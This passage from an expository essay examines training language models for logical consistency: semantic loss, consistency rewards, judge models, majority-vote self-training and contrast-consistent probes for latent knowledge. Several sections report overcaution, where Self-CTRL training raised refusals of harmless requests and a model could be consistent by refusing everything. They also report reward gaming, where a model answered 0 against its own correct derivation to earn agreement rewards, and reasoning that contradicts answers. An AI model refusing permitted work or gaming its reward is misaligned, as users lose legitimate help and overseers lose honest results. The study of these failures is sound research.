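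−ln[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b].

At 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of a consistent pair is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, so the loss is about 1.35.

| "Locked" (a) | "Not locked" (b) | Squared penalty | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 1.35 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.20 |

The two penalties differ in the last two rows because they are based on different meanings of a and b. If a and b are degrees of confidence, 0.5 and 0.5 is a reasonable answer when the model doesn't know whether the door is locked. But if they are the chances of saying "yes", the model will contradict itself half the time. Neither formula depends on whether the door is actually locked, so both give the same value if the model's "yes" and "no" are swapped throughout.

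The semantic loss can also target either law alone. For non-contradiction, the loss is −ln(1 − ab), which penalises answering "yes" to both a statement and its negation. For excluded middle, it is −ln[1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)], which penalises answering "no" to both. When a = 0.9 and b = 0.8, the losses are 1.27 for non-contradiction and 0.02 for excluded middle, so nearly all the loss comes from non-contradiction. When a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, they are 0.06 and 0.82, so most of it comes from excluded middle.

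### Which answer moves more?

The squared penalty has the same slope for both answers, so it pushes 0.9 and 0.8 down equally hard. But a network gets its probabilities by converting scores into values between 0 and 1, and a change in score has less effect on a probability close to either end. For a probability a, the effect is proportional to a(1 − a), which is 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.16 at 0.8, so the less confident answer moves more. If training could adjust the two scores independently, small steps would take the answers to about 0.69 and 0.31, where the penalty is zero.

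With the semantic loss, the slopes differ even before the squashing. They are

- for a: (2b − 1) / (a + b − 2ab), which is 2.31 at 0.9 and 0.8
- for b: (2a − 1) / (a + b − 2ab), which is 3.08.

Training adjusts each answer by an amount that depends on how confident the other answer is, so the weaker "yes" changes more. With a learning rate of 1 on the scores, one step takes the answers to 0.88 and 0.71, and four steps take them to 0.86 and 0.42. Once b is below 0.5, the slope for a changes sign, and a rises towards 1 while b continues towards 0. The model ends up assigning a probability near 1 to whichever statement it rated more likely at the start, even if that statement is false.

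When the model gives each statement a probability of 0.5, the slope of the semantic loss with respect to each probability is zero, even though the loss is 0.69. The model can get stuck there, but a slight preference for one of the statements is enough to start moving the probabilities apart.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used the squared penalty to train a probe on a model's activations, without changing the model's weights. A probe that always answered 0.5 would have had no penalty but would have been useless, so they added a second term, the square of the smaller of a and b. They describe this term as the law of excluded middle, but on its own it is also zero when a and b are both 0, which that law forbids. It is better described as a confidence requirement, which is not part of either law.

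### Pressure towards certainty

The semantic loss imposes the same requirement, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program looking at a traffic light under the rule that red and green are never on together. The loss is −ln(1 − rg), where r and g are the program's probabilities for the two lights. It reaches zero only if r or g is zero, so the program has to become certain that a particular light is off, even without evidence about which. This happens because the formula multiplies r and g as if the lights were independent. A program with a probability for each *combination* of lights could give half to "only red" and half to "only green", and so satisfy the rule while remaining unsure.

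*Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) replies that the overconfidence in this example comes from using a truncated version of the semantic loss on its own. In practice, developers often add the semantic loss to an ordinary loss that already pulls the probabilities towards the data.

A calculation with doors suggests that this only reduces the problem. Suppose that 70% of the doors a model can't tell apart are locked, and that it learns from correct labels for both statements. The ordinary loss alone is lowest when the model gives the two statements probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Adding the semantic loss, with the same weight as the ordinary loss on each statement, moves these to about 0.83 and 0.17. With a tenth of that weight, they are about 0.715 and 0.285. A developer who wants the model's probabilities to match the true frequencies would therefore do better to keep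 the weight small or use the squared penalty.

### Where the semantic loss came from

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced the semantic loss mainly to make better use of unlabelled data. A picture of a handwritten digit shows exactly one of ten digits, and training can penalise a network for breaking this rule even when the picture has no label. With only 100 labelled pictures and many unlabelled ones, adding the loss raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. When all the pictures were labelled, it made almost no difference. With two options instead of ten, the same rule gives the formula for the door.

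Another family of losses uses fuzzy logic, in which statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) converts rules into losses this way, including the rule that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. But fuzzy logics define "and" differently. If p and "not p" each have a truth value of 0.5, then "p and not p" gets 0.25 if we multiply the two values, 0.5 if we take the smaller, and 0 if we add them and subtract 1. Under the first two definitions, a contradiction is partly true. The semantic loss avoids this problem because it adds up the probabilities of the rows of a truth table that satisfy a rule, and no row satisfies "p and not p". For the same reason, it gives logically equivalent rules the same value.

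### Extending the loss to "if"

An "if" statement fails in only one row of its truth table, where the first part is true and the second false. Take the rule "if the door is locked, it is shut", and let c be the probability of "yes" to "is it true that the door is shut?" The semantic loss is

−ln[1 − a(1 − c)].

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 that the door is locked (a) but only 0.2 that it is shut (c). The loss is −ln 0.28, or about 1.27. Its slope is 2.86 for a and −3.21 for c, so training lowers the confidence in "locked" and raises the confidence in "shut", with a slightly stronger push on "shut". Raising "shut" corresponds to modus ponens, and lowering "locked" corresponds to modus tollens, the rule for inferring "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q".

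The formula does not determine which correction is right. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) discusses a program that classifies an object as a raven that isn't black, which violates the rule that all ravens are black. The object could be a black raven or some other thing that isn't black. The second is more likely, because the world contains far more things that are neither ravens nor black. A program could also satisfy every such rule by classifying nothing as a raven.

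### Training a language model on facts and rules

*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2025) applied the semantic loss to language models. It used BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts (for example, an albatross is a bird) and rules connecting them. The training set had 1,072 facts about 7 things, and a larger set 12,636 facts about 85 things. For each rule, the training program gives the model yes-or-no questions about the facts in it, puts the probabilities of "yes" into the formula, and adjusts the weights.

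Calanzone and colleagues first compared their method with ConCoRD, which leaves the model unchanged and uses a separate logic program to make its answers consistent. On the 85 things, a small model called Macaw-Large followed the rules 83% of the time before any training, 91% with ConCoRD, and 99% after training with the semantic loss. The trained model also answered faster than the model with ConCoRD because it needed no separate correction step. They suspect that the method carried over to new things because the facts about them closely resembled those in the training set.

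They then trained Meta's language model Llama 2 7B with three versions of the penalty. In the table, factual accuracy is an F1 score, which accounts for most of the statements being false. The next two columns give the share of negation pairs and of "if" rules on which the model's answers are consistent. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Model | Factual accuracy | Negation | "If" rules | Perplexity |
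|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 52.3 |
| Same, reasoning step by step | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, untrained | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 44.9 |
| 7B, ordinary training on facts | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 116.9 |
| 7B, negation penalty | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 62.2 |
| 7B, "if" penalty | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 67.2 |
| 7B, both penalties | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 62.2 |

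The model with the "if" penalty is nearly perfect on facts and rules, yet it gives a statement and its negation the same verdict 99% of the time. Learning that an albatross is a bird apparently also made it say "yes" to statements like "an albatross is not a bird". Training a model to follow one logical law can therefore make it violate another, so a developer has to include every law that matters in the penalty.

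The 0.98 for factual accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because this version of the penalty uses the correct answer for the first half of each rule. When that half is true, the formula reduces to −ln a − ln c, the ordinary loss for answering "yes" to both halves. The training program therefore performs the modus ponens, and the model learns the result. This helps most with facts that occur only as conclusions of rules, and the test used only such facts.

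Even with both penalties, Llama 2 contradicted itself on 18% of negation pairs. This 2023 model was very inconsistent to begin with, whereas GPT-5.4 rarely contradicts itself on a plain negation. The results show that the penalties work on a weak model, but the strongest current models have much less room to improve in this way.

Calanzone and colleagues also tested whether the training carries over from categories to their members. They trained Llama 2 7B on properties of six categories, including dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 more specific things. Factual accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and negation consistency from 0.26 to 0.42. But the model's score for inferring "not p" from "not q", given the rule "if p, then q", fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

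The method has other drawbacks. Perplexity rose by about a fifth with both penalties, though it did not change in a repeat of the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Somebody has to write down the rules in advance, and training on a false rule will make a model consistently wrong. Rules about many facts have enormous truth tables, but software can compress the calculation, which took 2.5 milliseconds for the rules in BeliefBank.

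The calculation is much harder for longer answers. The exact semantic loss requires the total probability of all the texts that satisfy the rule, and a model could write an enormous number of different paragraphs. *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) approximates this total by having the model write one text and considering only texts close to it.

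### Rewarding agreement

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a judge scores each one, and the training program makes answers with above-average scores more probable. In a common version called GRPO, each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of five answers score 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.4, so the two that scored 1 get an advantage of about 1.22 each and the others about −0.82. No formula has to connect the judge's score to the model's weights, so the judge can be another language model that checks whether two texts agree.

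In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) use this kind of training to make a model's account of its own behaviour agree with what it does. In their first experiment, they taught a model to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. They also taught it to state this probability for 50 of the coins. For 40 of the others, they rewarded the model when the probability it stated matched its own flips.

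The consistency training left out the last 10 coins. The researchers used R², which is 1 for a perfect match, to score how well the model's stated probabilities matched its own flips. For these 10 coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64, compared with 0.62 for a model trained on the correct probabilities of the other 90. Against the coins' actual probabilities, the consistency-trained model scored 0.63 and the other model 0.69. Training the model to match its own flips was therefore almost as effective as training it on the correct probabilities, but this could only work because its flips were already roughly right.

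The second experiment was about refusing requests. In one conversation, Llama 3.1 8B described when it would refuse a certain type of request, such as one that invites hate speech. In another, it responded to a request of that type. A jury of language models then scored whether the response followed the stated rule. When they conflict, training can change either the rule or the response, and Pres and colleagues tried both.

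- When they trained the stated rules to fit the behaviour, the rules became much better guides. Another model wrote requests that Llama should refuse according to its rule, and the share it did refuse rose from 36% to 92%.
- When they trained the behaviour to fit the rules, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on a safety test fell from 15% to 0.5%. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%.
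- When they trained both at once, 3.5% of the harmful requests succeeded and the model refused 7% of the harmless ones.

Pres and colleagues call the rise in unnecessary refusals small, but a user who gets one refusal in ten harmless requests might not agree.

A model can also earn a consistency reward without being useful. For example, a model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. Models also tended to drift towards rules like "be safe", which are compatible with almost any answer. The researchers had to add a reward for engaging with requests and ask for rules in a fixed, detailed form. They also needed to train on both requests the model would refuse and requests it would answer, because the jury cannot check what a model said about refusals if it never refuses anything in training.

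### Agreement with earlier verdicts

In Self-CTRL, both sides of the comparison come from the model in training. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, instead fix one side in advance. They studied judge models, which developers use to check whether another model's answer breaks a set of rules. A judge can read the rules all at once or one at a time. If breaking any rule counts as breaking the set, both methods should give the same verdict.

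Six judges applying 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's guidelines for its models gave conflicting verdicts on 40% to 80% of cases. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57. Judges that listed a verdict for every rule in a single response almost never contradicted that list. As with the probabilities of stock returns, the conflicts appeared between separate conversations.

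The researchers trained one judge, Gemma 4 31B, to make its verdict on a whole set of rules agree with its verdicts on the individual rules. They recorded the rule-by-rule verdicts before training, then rewarded the judge according to the estimated probability that a new verdict on the whole set would agree with them. On new cases, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. The judge changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the whole set but only 3.7% of its verdicts on single rules, so it became more consistent mainly by changing the former. Its reasoning also grew from about 1,600 tokens to 2,200.

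Liao and colleagues say that training in the opposite direction would have been equally valid. That option is worth considering because one false alarm among the 57 rules is enough to condemn an answer. If a judge wrongly reported a violation of each rule 2% of the time, independently of the others, it would condemn about 68% of answers that break no rules. A judge that learned to agree with those verdicts would become more consistent but less accurate. The researchers had no independent set of correct verdicts, so their results don't show whether this happened.

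### Rewarding correct answers instead

All these methods train for consistency directly, because the loss or the reward compares two answers. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* also does this, using the answer to the original question to set a target for the negated one. But developers more often reward a model for getting each answer right, which encourages consistency indirectly because two correct answers cannot contradict each other.

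Indirect pressure may be enough when a model has many correct answers to learn from. When Calanzone and colleagues gave Macaw-Large 75% of the training facts, ordinary training and the semantic loss both produced 98% consistency with the "if" rules. The semantic loss was clearly better only when training facts were scarce.

Indirect pressure works less well on parts of a response that nobody scores. In *Weather-R1*, Wu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer multiple-choice questions about weather maps, rewarding it for correct final answers. In 33% of its responses, the written reasoning did not support the option it chose. Most of these responses were contradictory, such as arguing for C and answering A, but in others the reasoning reached no conclusion. The proportion of responses with unsupported answers grew during training. In 11% of responses, the reasoning was faulty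 but the answer was correct, so the model still received the full reward.

Wu and colleagues then added a consistency reward. A second model read only the reasoning and picked the option it best supported, and the first model received 0.3 if this matched its answer. It also received 0.6 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The share of mismatched responses fell to 1.8%, while accuracy rose slightly, from 51.4% to 52.9%. The rewards still favoured correctness over consistency, since a correctly formatted response scored 0.7 if its answer was right but contradicted the reasoning, and 0.4 if its answer was wrong but followed from the reasoning.

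Rewarding a model for proofs that pass a computer's check covers its reasoning as well as its result. A sound checker never accepts both a proof of p and a proof of ¬p from the same consistent premises, and a proof by contradiction earns the reward only if it uses the contradiction correctly. However, the checker examines one proof at a time, so a model could earn the reward for proving that √2 is not a fraction and then tell a user in another conversation that it is.

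## Does a penalty for inconsistency produce understanding?

Training a model with a penalty for inconsistency can make its contradictions rare, but this shows only that the model complies with the law of non-contradiction. It can achieve a low penalty by being consistently wrong, by avoiding definite answers, or by learning to be consistent only on the kinds of question it saw in training. The opposing view is that when the training cases are varied enough, learning a general rule may be the easiest way to avoid contradictions.

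### Consistent falsehoods

Suppose a developer trains a model on n unrelated yes-or-no questions, each paired with its negation, and the penalty is zero whenever the model confidently gives opposite answers to the two questions in every pair. The model can do this in two ways for each pair, so there are 2ⁿ combinations of answers with no penalty, or about a million for twenty questions. Only one of these combinations is correct throughout, but the penalty is zero for all of them.

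Rules that connect the questions reduce the number. Take the rule "if Rex is a dog, Rex is a mammal".

| "Rex is a dog" | "Rex is a mammal" | Does it fit the rule? | Correct if Rex is |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | a dog |
| yes | no | no | (impossible) |
| no | yes | yes | a cat |
| no | no | yes | a parrot |

The rule that dogs are mammals eliminates only one of the four assignments, the one in which Rex is a dog but not a mammal. Choosing among the other three requires a fact about Rex, because the rule is true whatever he is. If the model learns from a correct label that Rex is a dog, the rule leads it to conclude that he is a mammal. But if Rex is a cat and the model believes he is a dog, a rule that dogs bark will lead it to a second false belief, that he barks.

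Comparing a model's answers to a statement and its negation can't even distinguish a model that is always right from one that is always wrong, but rules about "and" can. Suppose Rex is a dog and is awake, and a model reverses every correct answer. It will answer "no" to "Rex is a dog" and "yes" to "Rex is asleep", but also "yes" to "Rex is a dog and Rex is asleep", which is inconsistent with the first answer. Such a rule detects the total reversal, but it doesn't detect false answers that fit together, such as those describing Rex as a sleeping cat.

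A model's starting point largely determines which consistent set of answers it ends up with. The clearest evidence comes from training in which a model answers the same problem several times and is rewarded for each answer that matches the most common one. This training rewards agreement between repeated answers to one question, rather than consistency between answers to a statement and its negation, but in both cases the reward doesn't depend on truth. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Developers can add a bonus for trying other answers, but *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a bonus that treats all answers alike doesn't change their order of probability. Such a bonus can preserve some chance of a correct answer, but it can't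 correct a wrong majority.

The training can also make a good model worse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), accuracy on new problems collapsed at about the time the reward for agreement suddenly rose. In an extreme example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small Qwen model, after 846 training steps, correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel, and again answered 0. All its attempts agreed on 0, which earned the full reward, so the model had learned to give that answer even when it could still derive the right one.

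Such failures are not inevitable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes it as unsettled when training without labels works, and examines whole batches of questions for errors that have something in common. The training program averages its adjustments over a batch, so if the majority is wrong about different questions in unrelated ways, the errors may largely cancel out, whereas errors from a habit of answering 0 to everything would not.

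### Declining to answer

A model can avoid contradicting itself by never committing to an answer. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) measured both consistency and commitment on 204 logic problems. For each problem, they asked a model whether the premises entail a statement and, separately, whether the premises entail its negation. They counted the answers as inconsistent if the two probabilities of "yes" added up to more than 1. They counted the model as committed if one of the probabilities was at least 0.6 and exceeded the other by at least 0.1.

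| Model | Problems on which it committed itself | Correct when committed | Problems with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 79.4% | 34.6% | 100% |
| Phi-2 | 41.7% | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.9% | 50.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.4% | 80.0% | 6.4% |

Qwen2.5-3B usually answered "no" to both questions. Its two probabilities of "yes" added up to only 0.115 on average, and it gave a committed answer on just 15 problems. Counting only contradictions therefore makes it look by far the most logical model. TinyLlama had the opposite fault, with probabilities that added up to 1.698 on average and a violation on every problem.

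Some of Qwen's abstentions were correct, because the premises left about a third of those problems open. However, it abstained on more than 90% of problems whether the correct label was "true", "false" or "uncertain", so it was evidently not distinguishing the open problems from those it should have answered.

These models are very small and far weaker than current commercial ones. Mohammad and Hasan suggest that if developers penalise contradictions but not low coverage, larger models may learn to hedge instead of reason. They did not train any models, so this remains a hypothesis. Size alone doesn't explain the hedging, since a Llama model with eight billion parameters gave a definite answer to 39.6% of the problems.

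The choice of penalty affects how easily a model can escape this way. A penalty only for violating non-contradiction lets it answer "no" to everything, and the squared penalty lets it give every statement a probability of 0.5. If the model may also answer "I can't tell", the developer has to decide when to penalise that answer. Penalising it every time would push the model towards TinyLlama's behaviour, even on questions that can't be answered from the premises.

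### Learning only the tested format

Consistency can also depend on a superficial feature of the training questions. Suppose every training pair has the form "the X is locked" and "the X is not locked". A model could learn to reverse its answer whenever it sees the word "not". It would then do perfectly on pairs of the same form about new objects, such as gates and safes, and a developer who tested it only on these would conclude that it had learned a general rule. But it might still accept "the door is locked" along with "the door is unlocked" or "Anna failed to lock the door". It might also mishandle "the door is locked, not bolted", where "not" applies to "bolted" rather than "locked".

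Training a model to respect one logical relation doesn't guarantee that it will respect others. In the experiments with Llama 2, after training with a penalty based on "if" rules, the model gave the same verdict to almost every statement and its negation. A low penalty is therefore evidence of consistency on the relations and wordings that the developer included, but much weaker evidence of consistency on anything else.

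### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known attempt to use consistency to find truth is contrast-consistent search, the method Burns and colleagues used to train their probe with the squared penalty. They hoped to discover the knowledge stored in a model even when its answers are false. They reasoned that a statement and its negation always have opposite truth values, and that few other features of a text share this structure. A probe trained to detect it might therefore find truth without labels.

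The method works as follows:

1. Turn each question into two texts, one that answers it "yes" and one that answers it "no".
2. Record the model's activations for both. Subtract the average for all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and likewise for "no", so that the probe can't succeed just by detecting the last word.
3. Train the probe to give the two texts probabilities that add up to 1, with one of them close to 0.
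4. For a new question, average the probability for the "yes" text with 1 minus the probability for the "no" text.

The probes were right 71.2% of the time on average across five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. The researchers also tried to mislead one model, UnifiedQA, by putting wrongly answered questions into the prompt. This lowered the model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the probe's. However, the training can't determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", so the researchers reported whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy.

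Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that truth is not the only feature that can get the best possible score under this method. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, let h be 1 if the question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. A probe could then give the "yes" text a probability of h and the "no" text 1 − h. The two always add up to 1, so there is no penalty for inconsistency. One of them is always 0, so there is no penalty for lack of confidence. The probe gets the best possible score even though its verdicts depend only on that feature.

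This is the counting argument about 2ⁿ assignments in another form. It proves that such a probe would score perfectly, but not that training would find one or that a simple probe could compute h from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested what the method finds in practice. They took positive and negative film reviews and randomly added "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes could perfectly tell "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts.

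Real data would rarely contain such an odd distraction, so the researchers tried a more natural one. A prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. They acknowledge that the probes might only have detected whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt. In a subtler version, Alice always mislabelled texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, and the prompt did not state her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the probes reproduced her mistakes about companies while classifying other topics well.

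Alice's opinions could be consistent with each other, and so could those of a conspiracy theorist or a character in a novel. Keeping track of what such people would say can help a model predict text. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that adding more consistency requirements won't solve this problem, because a simulated person's beliefs can satisfy those too.

### What later work found

Later research has partly repaired the method. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) sorted the activations into groups of similar prompts and subtracted each group's average. This removes much of the difference between "Banana" and "Shed" prompts from the probe's input. In one model, accuracy on the reviews rose from 53% to 77%, compared with 94% for a probe trained on correct labels. They also failed to reproduce the result about companies in three other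 models, so that result may not be general. They don't claim to have solved the problem of distinguishing what a model knows from what a simulated character believes.

The original method may have worked because of its confidence term rather than its consistency term. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes with only one of the two terms on five datasets where the full method did well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, and between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term. They found that the confidence term steers the probe towards the features that vary most in the activations. When texts differ only in whether the answer is "yes" or "no", truth is often one of those features. Much of the method's success therefore seems to come from how prominent truth was in the activations.

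Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of methods on data with competing features. When they added text saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. On statements by politicians, nearly all the methods followed political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even when prompted about accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about contested political claims as about arithmetic. Such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because people would use these methods mainly where they had no correct answers to check against.

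These experiments did not change the models' weights. A probe can only choose among features already in the activations, whereas a consistency penalty on the whole model can change the features themselves. The argument about 2ⁿ assignments applies in both cases, because it depends only on the loss. The "Banana" result does not necessarily carry over to a model that is also trained on facts and ordinary text, because that training discourages it from basing its answers on a stray word.

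There is some more encouraging evidence from training whole models. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label a set of claims as true or false, then trained it on its own labels. A search program looked for labels that were logically consistent, so that two different answers to a maths problem could not both be labelled true. The labels also had to be mutually predictable, meaning the model could guess each one from all the others.

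| Task | Contrast-consistent search | Trained on its own labels | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking maths solutions | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |

Training the model on its own labels therefore worked almost as well as training it on correct ones. Removing logical consistency made results only moderately worse on the misconceptions, but on a third task, judging which of two responses was more helpful, the search without it almost always gave every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that consistency mainly prevents such useless solutions and that predictability accounts for most of the success.

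The method failed on an artificial task in which the "better" of two poems was the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to connect this with quality, and it did no better than guessing. The method could bring out a concept the model had already learned from text, but it did not produce a new one.

### When a general rule is the cheapest solution

A model might still learn non-contradiction from a consistency penalty, because a general rule can take up less of its capacity than memorised answers. To memorise consistent answers, the model has to store something for each pair of a statement and its negation, but a rule for negation takes the same space however many pairs there are. Suppose that each memorised pair takes one unit of the network's capacity and a general rule takes 500. Memorising 100 pairs would take less capacity than the rule, but memorising 10,000 would take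 20 times as much. Developers also often train with a small penalty on large weights, which favours solutions that use less capacity.

Experiments on arithmetic show that networks can move from memorising answers to calculating them. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, and there are 144 such sums. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported that small networks trained on part of a table like this soon gave the right answers to the sums they had seen, but did badly on the others. Much later in training, their accuracy on the unseen sums also rose, sometimes to almost 100%, an effect the researchers called grokking. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network that had learned to add on a 113-hour clock. They found that it had acquired a general method nobody had programmed into it, which treated numbers as angles and combined them with trigonometric identities.

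"Grok" is slang for understanding something deeply, but in machine learning it refers only to this late improvement on new cases. Still, a similar change for negation would refute the claim that a penalty can only produce memorised agreement. It would also meet much of the ability theorist's standard for understanding, since a general method should be more robust than a list of answers.

The analogy has an important weakness, because the networks in these experiments learned from correct sums, and a consistency penalty does not supply correct answers. The simplest general way to satisfy the penalty is a trivial rule that goes only by whether a sentence contains "not", and this rule works on any number of new pairs. The argument that training favors the simplest solution therefore supports something like a real grasp of negation only if the model must also get its facts right, which rules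 out the trivial rule. The cases must also be varied, since reacting to the word "not" would still be the simplest solution for ten thousand pairs about locks in the same wording.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical version of the argument from a penalty for inconsistency. It defines coherence as the probability a model gives to a whole set of answers, which is closer to mutual predictability than to logical consistency. Suppose a model gives "Rex is a dog" a probability of 0.5 and, given that he is a dog, "Rex is a mammal" a probability of 0.98. Then "dog" and "mammal" together have a probability of 0.49, while "dog" and "not a mammal" together have 0.01. A set of answers with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to describe in an ideal code, so the consistent pair needs about 1 bit and the contradictory pair about 6.6. The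 model gives a higher probability to the consistent pair even though nobody has written down the rule.

They prove that choosing answers with short descriptions, in this sense, amounts to a standard method for preventing a model from just memorising its training labels. A few correct labels fix some of the answers, and the preference for short descriptions helps to fill in the rest. Among methods of this family, using a model already trained on a lot of text gives the best worst-case guarantee on accuracy. The guarantee depends on how closely the model's predictions match the real source of the data. If the model has learned a popular misconception, a coherent set of false answers may have the shortest description.

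Evidence specific to logic is thinner. The experiments with BERT showed that the same kind of network can memorise facts about opposites or learn the rule, depending on how many attributes there are. ALiT, which exaggerates the effect of "not" during training, made Gemma change its answer far more often on unfamiliar sets of questions, but the model still had trouble when the excluded answer was the one it was most likely to give. Training on negation can therefore improve answers to new questions, but these results don't show a network moving from memorised consistency to a general rule for "not", as the clock networks did for addition.

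### Transfer tests

To find out which solution a model has learned, researchers would have to test it on cases the penalty did not cover. For example, they could train it only on pairs such as "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked", then test it on other kinds of pairs.

| Test | Expected result with a general rule | Expected result with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| New forms of denial, such as "unlocked", "failed to lock" or a sentence in Welsh | Consistency improves here too | Little improvement outside the trained wording |
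| A "not" that denies something else, as in "locked, not bolted" | The answer about "locked" stays the same | The answer reverses |
| A new log entry in which somebody opens the door | The answers to both statements change together | One answer changes, or neither does |
| A mixture of questions that the log settles and questions that it leaves open | The model commits itself on the first kind and abstains on the second | It abstains, or commits itself, at similar rates on both |
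| A different use of the law, such as spotting incompatible reports or completing a proof by contradiction | Some improvement without further training | No improvement |

The last test is the most demanding. A model could have a general rule for answering questions about negation and still not use it in proofs, so failing this test would show that the rule has limits, not that the model had memorised its answers. On the other tests, researchers should report accuracy and coverage along with consistency. Otherwise, a model could appear to pass by giving consistent but false answers or by answering "I can't tell".

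Language models are already trained on ordinary text containing words like "unlocked", so a good score after the penalty might have nothing to do with it. The researchers would also need to measure how much the model improved over its score before the extra training. They could then give a second copy of the original model the same amount of training with the pairs shuffled, so that the penalty links "the door is locked" to "the lamp is not on". If both copies improved equally, the logical relation between the statements would not be the cause of the improvement.

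Varying the number and variety of the training pairs would more directly test the argument that a network learns a rule when doing so is easier than memorising the cases. If the argument is right, consistency on unfamiliar forms should stay low while memorising is easy and rise once the pairs are numerous and varied enough. Researchers should also continue training well after the penalty on the original pairs has reached zero, since the clock networks improved on new sums only after they had mastered the old ones. The strongest commercial models would be poor subjects, because they already make few mistakes with plain negation and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text they were trained on. Small networks trained from scratch on invented facts would avoid both problems, although a rule that emerged in them might not emerge the same way in a model first trained on ordinary text.

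## Could a system reason without error and still not comprehend?

Suppose a language model passes all these transfer tests, and every other test of its answers we can think of. It never contradicts itself about doors, it finds the mistakes in other people's proofs, and it can explain what else would change if the law of non-contradiction failed. Several philosophers have argued that such a system might still not understand the law.

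### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that converses perfectly by looking everything up. English has a finite number of words, so two people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Programmers could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a user types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the user's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

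If the user types "the door is locked and the door is not locked", the machine prints a sensible objection because a programmer thought of that reply in advance. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. Two systems could therefore give equally good answers to every possible question even though only one of them is intelligent. Block used the name psychologism for the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He allowed that this processing could be unlike ours, and thought it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent merely because they reasoned by quite different methods.

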